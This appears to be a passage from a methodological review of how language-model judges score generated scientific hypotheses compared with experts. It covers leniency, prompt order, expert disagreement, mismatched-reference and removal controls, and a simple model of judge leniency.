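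If reasons written after a verdict are unreliable, one remedy is to make the judge collect its evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models, each of which compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. With the baseline prompt, the judge gave a verdict and then a short explanation. With the evidence-first prompt, it wrote notes supported by quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not change them.

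Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively. When the summaries had no labels, the baseline judges never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. With the evidence-first prompt, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

A third prompt gave the judges criteria such as accuracy and completeness but let them decide without fixed notes. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels, but in only 8% to 22% when labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program. A detailed rubric may not be enough to stop a judge from finding differences that aren't there.

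The experiment is weaker evidence that judges follow the content of a label. Without labels, the baseline judges chose the first of the two summaries 46% to 55% of the time. With labels, they chose it 75% to 100% of the time, whether the labels were correct or reversed. Adding labels therefore shifted the judges toward the first summary regardless of which label it carried. Since nearly all the pairs were ties, a judge that always declared a tie would have scored very well. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no confidence intervals.

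### Explaining before or after the score

Since Yang and colleagues' prompt doesn't specify an order, GPT-4o may have given its score before or after any explanation. Studies of other judging tasks disagree about which order is better, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. In one comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model scored 83.48 when it reasoned before its verdict, ten points higher than without reasoning.

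*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the opposite when an open model graded short text continuations. The model's scores agreed better with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things, and a judge that scores consistently can still score too high.

Reasoning also seems to overturn few first verdicts. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared the verdict at the start of a judge's output with the one it reached after writing more. Judges that opened with a verdict changed it on at most 5.5% of pairs. This might mean that the reasoning mostly justified a choice already made, or that the first choice was usually sound.

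Some judges would normally have written something else before their verdict. When forced to give a verdict immediately, they mostly chose whichever response in the pair came first. On those pairs, swapping the order of the two responses changed the forced verdict 90% of the time, compared with 47.5% for verdicts given after a full answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, moving by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

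None of these studies scored hypotheses against a reference, where explaining before scoring could help or hurt. Going through the key points one by one might help a judge detect a missing one, but it would also give the judge more opportunity to draw a link as loose as the one between the Hofmeister series and guanidine sulfate.

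## What experts weigh when they score the same hypothesis

If experts marked hypotheses down for being unclear, as Yang and colleagues suggest, the gap exists at least partly because the judge and the experts were measuring different things. The judge scored how much of the published hypothesis appeared in the generated one, while the experts scored something closer to whether they could use the generated hypothesis.

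These questions can easily have different answers. A proposal that mentions ruthenium, nitrogen doping and heavy water among a dozen other ingredients may cover every key point but leave a chemist unable to tell which ingredients matter. A clear, workable plan with a different catalyst and a different source of deuterium could score 0.

### The ruthenium proposal

MOOSE-Chem's proposal for the deuterium paper is one of the few for which Yang and colleagues print a chemist's comments. The proposal calls for ruthenium nanoparticles in nitrogen-doped graphene, a reactor with palladium-coated membranes, deuterium from both deuterium gas and heavy water, and machine learning to adjust the conditions as the reaction runs. It gives specific figures, such as particles 2 to 4 nanometres across and a nitrogen doping level of 12% to 14%.

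The chemist gave the proposal a score of 3, crediting the ruthenium and the heavy water. The chemist noted that the proposal doesn't explain how deuterium becomes bound to the ruthenium, which they considered essential to explaining the reaction. They also called the stated doping level "highly suggestive" and worth investigating, but didn't count the doping as a match.

Neither comment is about coverage. Yang and colleagues don't list the mechanism among the inspirations for this paper or explain it in their statement of the published hypothesis, so leaving it out shouldn't lower a proposal's score under the rubric. It may not have lowered this one's, since two key points out of three are enough for a 3. The comment on doping is a favourable one about usefulness.

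Crediting the doping as well would have raised the score to a 4 or a 5, and whether a rater did so could depend on the wording of the key point. Yang and colleagues' breakdown of the paper lists "Nitrogen-doped electrode" as an inspiration, without specifying that the ruthenium must contain the nitrogen. If the list of key points used the same wording, a rater could reasonably count the doped graphene, while one who went by the full published hypothesis would give a 3. Those two raters would disagree about content rather than clarity.

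The case is therefore a poor illustration of Yang and colleagues' explanation. The chemist described the match as strong and never called the proposal unclear. The chemist in the hydrogel case also praised the proposal as a source of inspiration. These comments suggest that the chemists considered usefulness while scoring coverage, but not that they lowered a score because of it. Yang and colleagues don't give GPT-4o's scores for the same texts, so we can't tell from these cases what caused any gap.

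### What researchers reward in an idea

Language-technology research provides better evidence on vagueness. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers write 298 reviews of ideas from human experts and from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model first rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who wrote them. The reviewers then scored each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. They had no published answer for comparison.

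The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 on average. But Si and colleagues put vagueness about implementation first in their list of the AI ideas' common failings. One reviewer found an idea so "general and vague" that they couldn't answer one of the questions on the form. The AI ideas had this failing even though they were longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human experts' 902. This suggests that experts notice when a machine-written idea is hard to act on, though Si and colleagues didn't measure how much vagueness lowered the scores.

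The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10).

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found different priorities. The researchers contacted scientists about 121,640 of their recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. For each preprint, a language model extracted the research puzzle and its context, and other models proposed hypotheses from those alone. Each scientist then rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and rated how willing they would be to adopt each one. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

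In Bao and colleagues' study, an idea's probability of being true counted more than twice as much towards scientists' willingness to adopt it as either its novelty or its feasibility did. This differs from Si and colleagues' result, perhaps partly because Si's reviewers judged a stranger's idea roughly as they would for a conference, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would take up themselves. The field probably matters too. An experiment with prompts costs little, whereas a failed laboratory project can cost a great deal, and Bao and colleagues found the strongest preference for safe ideas in biology and medicine. Only 3% of their preprints were in chemistry, so neither study is a good guide to how chemists weigh these qualities.

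The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. They rated such ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. This could be because they were attached to their own work, or because they had already studied the question and knew which hypotheses their results supported.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI systems on computer science. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a published paper and proposed a new method from them. In more than 6,000 comparisons, 105 researchers chose between two proposals without knowing which systems had written them. Systems whose proposals were closer to the published paper did no better with the researchers (rank correlation −0.04). The matched score rewards this closeness, so a system could improve its matched score without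 making its proposals more attractive to researchers.

The experts' overall preferences correlated most closely with specificity, meaning concrete technical detail such as a formula or a way to measure success. The top systems wrote structured proposals with algorithms and experiment plans, while the weakest often wrote something like an abstract or used general terms without defining them. However, all five qualities that the experts judged were correlated above 0.95 across systems, so it is uncertain whether specificity had a special role.

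Experts slightly preferred longer proposals. When two systems had similar ratings, experts chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time for overall quality and 58.7% for specificity. Language-model judges had about the same preference, choosing the longer proposal for overall quality in 58.9% of the cases where they picked a winner. A shared preference of this size can't explain why a judge would score proposals higher than experts do.

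In these comparisons, MOOSE-Chem running on GPT-4o came last of the 24 systems, below GPT-4o working alone. The difference in their ratings implies that experts would prefer plain GPT-4o about 71% of the time. In the chemistry study, though, MOOSE-Chem's best scores were the highest of the four systems under every judge. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues moved the system to computer science and removed its chemistry literature. Even so, a method that is good at recovering key points doesn't necessarily produce proposals that researchers want to pursue.

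### Judges and experts on the same question

Differences in what judges and experts are asked to rate do not fully explain why their scores differ. Bao and colleagues gave three language-model judges the same rubric and rating scale as the scientists, yet the correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any quality. This was true even of the best judge, which could search the literature.

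The judges also bunched their ratings in the upper middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings grew by only 0.33 points on a 1-to-9 scale. A judge like this will overrate poor ideas and underrate excellent ones, even if its average is about right. But in the easier chemistry experiment, GPT-4o's best scores were mostly 5s and 3s, so bunching alone doesn't explain the gap there.

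Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. The biology version picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The best ready-made model of the same kind was close to chance on all three. Experts' preferences therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn, but a general-purpose judge doesn't reproduce that pattern when prompted with the rubric.

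Bao and colleagues calculated that two peer reviewers at the same conference agree on which of two submissions is better about 61% of the time. Their model's results are higher, but it was predicting one scientist's preferences between short ideas, while the reviewers were different people judging whole papers.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared the choices of 14 judges with those of their experts. On overall quality, guessing would have matched the experts about 51% of the time. GPT-4o matched them 59.5% of the time, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 72.6%. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%. The researchers think the judges are poor at detecting ideas that sound plausible but have weak methods. This fits the chemistry results, where GPT-4o hardly ever found a flaw in hypotheses that the experts considered flawed.

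Judges may also weigh the qualities they do notice differently from experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research which found that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. The feasibility results suggest that models can focus on validity and still assess it poorly.

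Judge and expert scores had seemed closer in a 2023 social-science study by the chemistry paper's lead author. In that study, GPT-4 and the experts rated hypotheses directly for qualities such as novelty, with no published answer to compare them with. Yang and colleagues recall that the two sets of scores were highly consistent, but they doubted that a language model could rate chemistry hypotheses reliably enough in the same way. In the chemistry study, judge and expert scores differed even though the judges had a published hypothesis for comparison. The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest, because Bao and colleagues found only weak agreement on similar questions with newer judges and far more raters.

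### How good a standard the experts are

Experts disagree with one another as well. The two sets of chemists' scores were within a point of each other in 85% of cases, but agreement is much lower when experts have no reference to compare with. Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two groups and checked whether both put the same ideas in the top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of full papers at two large machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Si and colleagues think ideas are harder to judge because reviewers can't see results.

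Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge can appear to do. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Suppose that experts vote independently, that there are no ties, and that each expert sides with the majority view with probability p. Then:

chance that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.568, p must be about 0.68. Even a judge that always sided with the majority would match an individual expert only 68% of the time, or less if some pairs are harder to judge than others. Gemini's 72.6% is above this limit, so the two figures probably don't describe equally difficult pairs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between experts only on proposals that at least two of them had compared.

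Random disagreement cancels out over many hypotheses, so it can't explain why a judge would score higher than experts on average, but consistent strictness among the experts could. Only two chemists scored the hypotheses in the chemistry study, too few for differences in personal strictness to average out.

An expert's own standard can shift too. When 63 researchers rated the same idea on two occasions, their average rating rose by about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. That equals about a quarter of a point on the matched score's 0-to-5 scale, which is small compared with a gap of one or two points. The researchers weighted different qualities much the same both times, with clarity counting about as much as applicability.

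The experts' knowledge of the subject may matter more. Of the 51 chemistry papers, 22 are in organic chemistry, 21 in polymer, 5 in analytical and 3 in inorganic. Two PhD students can hardly have been specialists in all four fields. Even with the published hypothesis in front of them, they could have missed a key point that a proposal expressed in unfamiliar terms. Yang and colleagues don't report which papers matched each student's speciality, so we can't check whether the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics.

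Experts can also be too generous. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up their study of research ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. New reviewers then scored the resulting papers and code without knowing whether the idea came from a person or a machine. The table gives the average scores for the same ideas before and after the work, on a scale of 1 to 10.

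| Quality | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas hardly changed except on their overall score, which fell by about 0.6 points. The AI ideas started ahead and finished behind. With so few ideas, the final difference could be chance, but the difference in how far the scores fell is too large to be. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers of an untested idea often have to speculate, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results.

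All the AI ideas came from a system that ran on a 2024 model, so newer systems might do better. The human reviewers' mistake is still relevant, because they expected too much of the ideas even after reading them closely. A chemist who calls an untested proposal useful or not useful is making a prediction, and such predictions can be wrong by as much as the gap between the judge's scores and the experts'. Deciding whether a proposal contains a nitrogen-doped electrode only requires reading two texts. Experts' opinions on coverage should therefore be a more reliable standard for the judge than their opinions on usefulness.

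### Scoring content, clarity and usefulness separately

When an expert gives only one number, nobody else can tell how much of it reflects coverage. If the expert also gave a separate score for coverage alone, the gap would split into two parts:

gap = (judge's coverage score − expert's coverage score) + (expert's coverage score − expert's single score)

Suppose the judge gives a hypothesis a 5 and the expert's single score is 3. If the expert's coverage score is 5, the two agree about the content, and the whole gap is a construct difference, because the expert took two points off for something else, such as clarity. If the expert's coverage score is 3, they disagree about the content. Either the judge was lenient or the expert missed a real match, and someone has to reread the two texts to find out which.

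Separate scores would have made the chemist's opinion of the ruthenium proposal easier to interpret. The chemist could have given it a 3 for coverage, a lower score for explaining the mechanism and a higher one for suggesting a useful experiment. A developer checking whether the system had rediscovered the paper would use the coverage score, while a chemist looking for ideas to try would care more about the score for the experiment.

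Separate scores help only if experts can judge each quality separately. Si and colleagues' reviewers apparently could, since their feasibility scores had almost no correlation with their novelty or excitement scores. The near-perfect correlations in *Ideation Arena* are less encouraging, though they compare whole systems, and a system that writes well may do better on everything. Experts could reduce the risk of one judgment influencing another by marking the key points before giving any opinion of the whole proposal.

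Experts can't always separate clarity from coverage, however. A chemist who can't tell whether a muddled proposal puts the nitrogen in the ruthenium or the graphene can't say whether it contains the key point. A yes-or-no mark would hide that problem, so the form needs a third option, "too unclear to tell". Researchers could then test Yang and colleagues' explanation directly by counting how often experts chose that option for key points the judge had credited.

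## Tests that separate leniency from real relatedness

Separate scores for coverage and clarity would show whether a judge and an expert disagree about what a hypothesis contains, but not which of them is right. To determine that, a researcher needs to score pairs of texts whose shared content is known in advance. The easiest way to make such pairs is to match hypotheses with the wrong paper.

### Scoring against the wrong reference

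In a mismatched-reference control, the judge and the experts score a hypothesis that a system wrote for one paper against the key points of another. The hypothesis and key points should have almost nothing in common, so the score should be near 0. The researcher then compares the gap between the judge's and the experts' scores on mismatched pairs with the gap on true pairs.

In an invented example, the judge averages 3.8 on true pairs and the experts average 2.6. The table shows two results the control might give.

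| Pairs | Judge | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mismatched, if the judge is uniformly lenient | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Mismatched, if the gap depends on shared content | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the judge gives mismatched pairs an average of 1.5, it is adding 1.2 points regardless of what the two texts share. These pairs share almost nothing that the experts could have overlooked, so leniency explains the gap. If the average is 0.9 instead, uniform leniency would explain about half the gap.

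If the judge gives mismatched pairs 0.3, it scores higher than the experts only where the texts have something in common, and three explanations remain. The experts may be missing real matches, the judge may be giving partial links too much credit, or the experts may be taking marks off for something else, such as poor clarity. Those deductions wouldn't show on mismatched pairs, which have hardly any marks to lose.

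The choice of wrong reference affects the scores. For a proposal about the deuterium paper, the thermogalvanic hydrogel paper would be a distant reference, and another paper on ruthenium catalysts would be a close one. A judge that accepts loose links may give the hydrogel paper no points and the other ruthenium paper a 2, because the ruthenium papers share so much vocabulary. But a close reference may also share a real key point, so experts have to score those pairs too. If only the judge's scores rise as the references get closer, the judge and the experts disagree about partial links, and someone has to check the links one by one.

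Rejecting a mismatched reference, even a closely related one, is easier than real scoring. The mismatched reference usually answers a different research question, so a judge can reject the pair on topic alone, whereas a generated hypothesis and its own reference answer the same question. A harder control would use a reference that gives a different answer to the same question. For the deuterium paper, a researcher could write a decoy reference in which an iridium compound takes the deuterium from labelled benzene, then score the ruthenium proposals against it. A judge that gave them a 2 or a 3 would be giving credit for the shared goal.

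The control takes little effort to run with the judge. TOMATO-Chem's 51 papers supply 50 wrong references for every hypothesis, and the experts need to score only a sample of the pairs.

### Controls that researchers have run

Controls of this kind on scientific hypotheses seem to be scarce, but Choi (2026) describes one in *ShadowMiner v1*. The ShadowMiner system read AI papers from before 2026 and proposed 103 hypotheses on nine topics. OpenAI's o3 then looked for each hypothesis in later papers, with three votes on every pair, and found matches for 40. When Choi had o3 compare each hypothesis with five papers on an unrelated topic instead, it found a match for only one. Even that pair may have been related, since both texts were about filtering bad search results.

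o3 looks strict on that evidence, but when Choi had GPT-5 judge the 40 real matches again without seeing o3's answers, GPT-5 rejected 22 of them, including all seven that o3 had accepted by two votes to one. A judge can therefore reject nearly every unrelated pair and still accept related pairs that another judge would reject. No experts scored the pairs, so we can't tell which model was right.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) report a similar pattern on a different task. They used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint about a text pointed to an error that human annotators had marked. As a check, they paired complaints with errors from other texts. The model accepted 0 of 298 mismatched pairs from news summaries and 3 of 300 from answers based on retrieved documents.

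On the real pairs, a second model agreed closely with the first about the retrieved-document answers but was much stricter about the news summaries. It credited 75% of the summary pairs in one comparison, where the first model credited 96%, and 72% in another, where the first credited 91%. Kumar and colleagues call their matching model "lenient but not credulous" on the summaries.

Both results look like the invented case in which the gap depends on shared content, but they are weak evidence about the matched score because the verdicts were yes or no. A judge that answers "no match" might still have given the same pair a 1 or a 2 on a six-point scale, and a yes-or-no control would not show this. No published control appears to use the matched score and compare the judge with experts, so it is unknown how GPT-4o would have scored MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses against the wrong papers.

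A hypothesis can also score high against many references because it is vague. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) uses a design that would detect this. It measures how much a language model's feedback on a research paper overlaps with the human reviews of that paper, then with reviews of another paper from the same journal and category. If the feedback is generic, the overlap should hardly fall. Similarly, a vague hypothesis would score about as well against its neighbours' references as against its own, while a specific one would not.

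### Why a control needs both kinds of pair

A test of a judge needs both related and unrelated pairs, or the judge could pass by accepting everything or rejecting everything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether citations were real, and its pipeline agreed with hand-checked labels 96% of the time. By the paper's own account, a judge that called every citation real could have done equally well on that check, so the 96% figure can't rule out leniency. A further breakdown showed that the judge wasn't lenient. When it overruled a stricter program and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45, and wrongly rejecting real citations was its more common error.

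*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same items. Judges saw either two copies of one answer, where only a tie is correct, or a good answer and a worse one. The paper calls a preference between two identical answers "dark current", by analogy with the signal a light sensor gives in the dark.

Across 102 items, two Qwen models never chose one copy over the other, under either neutral or strict instructions. Their ability to identify the better answer varied much more.

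| Judge | Better answer chosen, neutral instructions | Better answer chosen, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87% | 79% |

The test with identical answers gave a perfect result in all four cases, so it would have missed the loss. An earlier, smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues suggests that the loss comes from scoring real differences as ties. Under strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B stopped reporting false differences between equally good answers, but it also scored more of the slightly unequal pairs as ties, and its success at detecting a small real difference fell from 94% to 50%.

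Averages can also hide a judge's weakness on one kind of item. In a larger run of 485 items, one judge passed both tests overall, but when given strict instructions it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions. A chemistry judge might likewise handle materials well and reaction conditions badly, so a researcher should report results separately for each kind of key point.

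### Changing what the hypothesis shares

Mismatched pairs show how a judge scores texts with nothing in common. Paraphrase and removal tests cover the range of relatedness where most generated hypotheses fall.

In the paraphrase test, a researcher rewrites the published hypothesis in different vocabulary and has the judge and the experts score it as if a system had generated it. The correct score is 5. If experts miss real matches, they will mark the paraphrase down when it uses unfamiliar terms, while the judge will still score it close to 5. If both give it a 5, missed matches become a less likely explanation for the gap. The test can't reveal leniency, because the paraphrase deserves the maximum score.

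Some change in the judge's score will be noise. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) account for this by having a judge decide each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. They subtract the judge's rate of agreement with itself under the same wording from its rate across wordings. If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time under the same wording but only 85% of the time under new wording, the new wording accounts for a drop of 10 percentage points. They don't interpret the result when same-wording agreement is below 90%, because an already inconsistent judge has little agreement left to lose.

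Rewording disrupted verdicts most on the one task of their four that used a 1-to-5 scale, where the effect was about three times the next largest. They reworded the instructions rather than the text being assessed, but the same four-way comparison would work for a reworded reference.

The removal test starts with a paraphrase that contains every key point, then removes the points one at a time. For the deuterium paper, the full version scores 5 under the rubric. The score drops to 3 without the nitrogen doping, 2 when the heavy water is also removed, and 0 when the ruthenium electrode is removed too. A lenient judge's scores would fall more slowly, perhaps to 5, 3 and 1 after the same three removals. Experts who miss matches would score even the full version below 5.

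A judge might also lower its score because the text has become shorter or less complete. In a study of whether documents are up to date, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each real fault with a matched decoy and subtracts the judge's false alarms on the decoys from the faults it catches for the right reason. Here the decoy would be a version that omits a detail of similar length, such as the reaction temperature, instead of a key point. The score should fall only when the key point is removed.

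Researchers can also use removal on generated hypotheses. If the judge gives a proposal credit for nitrogen doping and the experts don't, researchers can delete the passage the judge cited and have it score the proposal again. If the score doesn't change, the passage probably didn't earn the credit. If the score falls, the passage affected it but could still be a poor match for nitrogen doping.

The closest published evidence on partial matches comes from trivia questions. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had thirteen model judges mark answers to 400 questions as correct or incorrect against reference answers. People agreed almost perfectly with each other on the same task, so nearly all the disagreement came from the judges. The researchers then sorted the errors in 900 answers from one weak model and counted how often two of the best judges caught each kind.

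| Error in the answer | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 98% | 97% |
| Leaves some items out | 80% | 60% |
| Not specific enough | 34% | 23% |

An example of the last kind is a list of Tudor monarchs that has "Edward" and "Mary" in place of Edward VI and Mary I. Both judges were very good at rejecting plainly wrong answers but poor at rejecting nearly right ones. The human raters had a written rule to reject answers that weren't specific enough. The judges' basic prompt doesn't include that rule, which may partly explain why they accepted nearly right answers. The chemistry study may have the same problem, because its judge's prompt differs from the published scale.

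Some of the weaker judges failed much easier checks. They accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a question that called for a name, and sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference.

### Overrating in search results

Research on search engines provides a larger test of graded scores. To evaluate a search engine, researchers need ratings of how well each passage answers a query, and many now get these from language models instead of people. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, SIGIR 2026) compared four small open models with human raters on passages from the 2019 and 2020 editions of the TREC Deep Learning Track, a standard collection. People had rated these passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

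Each cell below gives the percentage of passages that the model rated above the human score, then the percentage it rated below.

| Judge | 0-to-3 scale, 2019 | 0-to-3 scale, 2020 | Yes or no, 2019 | Yes or no, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62 / 8 | 67 / 5 | 38 / 4 | 45 / 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 / 12 | 51 / 8 | 19 / 11 | 19 / 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 10 | 55 / 7 | 22 / 7 | 22 / 4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47 / 10 | 45 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 23 / 3 |

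On the 0-to-3 scale, the models rated about half the passages too high and roughly a tenth too low. Their average scores were 0.46 to 0.90 points above the human averages, or about 0.8 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Most of the errors were small. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. A yes-or-no control can miss this kind of leniency.

Some of the asymmetry comes from random error rather than leniency. A passage with a human score of 0 can only be overrated, so random error raises the average score when many passages deserve a 0. The models' confidence did not help identify the errors, since on the yes-or-no task it averaged over 95% for both right and wrong verdicts.

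Comparing two passages avoids the problem at the bottom of the scale. Yu and colleagues showed the models pairs in which people had rated one passage higher, and asked for the better one in both orders. They counted a tie when a model's choice changed with the order. Ties made up 24% to 45% of the results, and the models chose the lower-rated passage both times in only 4% to 10%. Excluding ties, the models chose the higher-rated passage 85% to 93% of the time. Even when one passage was the best available and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of the comparisons were ties.

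The models seldom ranked the worse passage higher, but they often tied passages that differed greatly in quality. Yu and colleagues regard these ties as overrating of the worse passage. The comparisons don't quite show that, because a model that can't tell two passages apart might be underrating the better one.

The experiment that bears most directly on relatedness added a single sentence to the start of passages that both the humans and the model had rated irrelevant. There were three versions:

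- **Meaning only.** The sentence answered the query without using its words. For "do goldfish grow", it was about orange cyprinids getting bigger throughout their lives.
- **Words only.** The sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together, and answered nothing.
- **The query itself.** The sentence was just "do goldfish grow".

A judge that recognized meaning would reward the sentence about cyprinids and ignore the other two. Most of the models gave the cyprinid version only a 1 or a 2, although it directly answered the query. The words alone could also raise scores. Gemma scored them about as high as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave them a 0. When Yu and colleagues inserted the query itself, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages a perfect 3, whereas Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. The same judge could therefore score a direct answer too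 low and an irrelevant passage too high because it contained the query's words.

In a separate test, shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its score, and lengthening low-scoring passages raised their scores. Switching between active and passive voice made no consistent difference. Paraphrases of a reference should therefore keep its length.

All four models are small, and larger ones may be less easily misled. An earlier study, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), included GPT-4o, the judge in the chemistry study. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o labelled 32% of passages relevant, compared with 33% for the human raters, so it had almost no overall leniency. With two longer prompts, the figure rose to 38% and 41%. The figures for Claude 3 Opus ranged from 50% to 71%.

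But even GPT-4o's errors were related to shared vocabulary. The irrelevant passages it accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. This could matter for hypotheses, because a proposal and its reference answer the same question, so they share many words whatever methods they propose. Shared vocabulary might raise the judge's scores on true pairs and leave mismatched ones near 0, which would look just like real relatedness.

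A researcher could easily adapt the insertion test. If the key point is "nitrogen-doped electrode", they could take a proposal that lacks nitrogen doping and write two versions of it. The first would add an ammonia treatment, which supplies the nitrogen without mentioning doping. The second would mention nitrogen doping only as something earlier studies had tried. Only the first version deserves credit for the key point. Experts who gave it no credit would be missing a match, and a judge that gave credit to the second would be lenient.

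### A simple model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues propose a measure of leniency for yes-or-no verdicts. They assume that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability Pc. Otherwise, it returns "correct" with probability P+, regardless of the answer. A P+ above 0.5 means that the judge is more likely to accept an answer than reject it when it isn't applying the criteria.

A good answer can be accepted in either way, and a bad answer rejected in either way, so:

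true positive rate = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

true negative rate = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

Adding the two lines makes P+ cancel out, which leaves 1 + Pc on the right. Therefore:

Pc = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

P+ = (1 − true negative rate) ÷ (1 − Pc)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 75% of bad ones. Then Pc, the share of the time the judge applies the criteria, is 0.95 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.70, and P+, the share of the remaining answers it accepts, is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83. The same calculation could work for the matched score if each key point is treated as a separate yes-or-no decision.

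Thakur and colleagues found P+ above 0.5 for ten of the eleven judges for which they report it. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both had a Pc of 0.87, with P+ values of 0.69 and 0.90 respectively. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, which had a P+ of 0.19.

A high P+ doesn't always mean that a judge's average is too high. If a share s of the answers is really correct, the model implies that:

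judge's pass rate − s = (1 − Pc) × (P+ − s)

In the trivia test, people marked about 70% of the answers correct. For Llama-3 70B, the formula gives an excess of 2.6 percentage points, and the actual excess was 2.7. For GPT-4 Turbo, it gives almost exactly 0, and the judge's actual rate was about one percentage point below the human raters' rate.

Real matches are rare in rediscovery tests. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, only 3% to 15% of each frontier model's hypotheses matched. If the true share of matches, s, were 10%, a judge with GPT-4 Turbo's error rates from the trivia test would pass nearly 18% of the hypotheses. A judge that is accurate on average in one test can therefore report nearly double the true success rate in another without becoming more lenient.

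The model's weak point is its assumption that a judge makes mistakes at random, regardless of the answer. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of plainly wrong answers but only 34% of unspecific ones. If we assume that GPT-4 Turbo accepts 95% of good answers, the model gives very different results for the two kinds of bad answer.

| Bad answers in the test | True negative rate | Pc | P+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | 98.3% | 0.93 | 0.25 |
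| Not specific enough | 33.9% | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The same judge looks strict in one row and extremely lenient in the other. Mismatched references resemble plainly wrong answers, so estimating P+ from them alone would probably understate the judge's leniency towards partial matches. The estimate should also include near misses, such as the versions with one key point removed.

### Checking the disputed links

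When the judge and the experts still disagree about partial matches, a researcher can test whether the links hold up under a stricter criterion, a counter-argument or a second review by the experts.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) shows how much the judging criterion matters. The study gave a language model hints until it arrived at the idea in a recent deep-learning paper, and measured the hints in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A loose judge accepted any concrete idea with the same research direction and type of contribution, while a strict judge also required the paper's central object and defining mechanism. On the 74 papers where Claude Opus 5 satisfied the strict judge, it needed an average of 57 bits to satisfy the loose judge and 72 to satisfy the strict one. An idea can therefore share a paper's direction and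 still be about 15 bits of hints away from its central object and mechanism.

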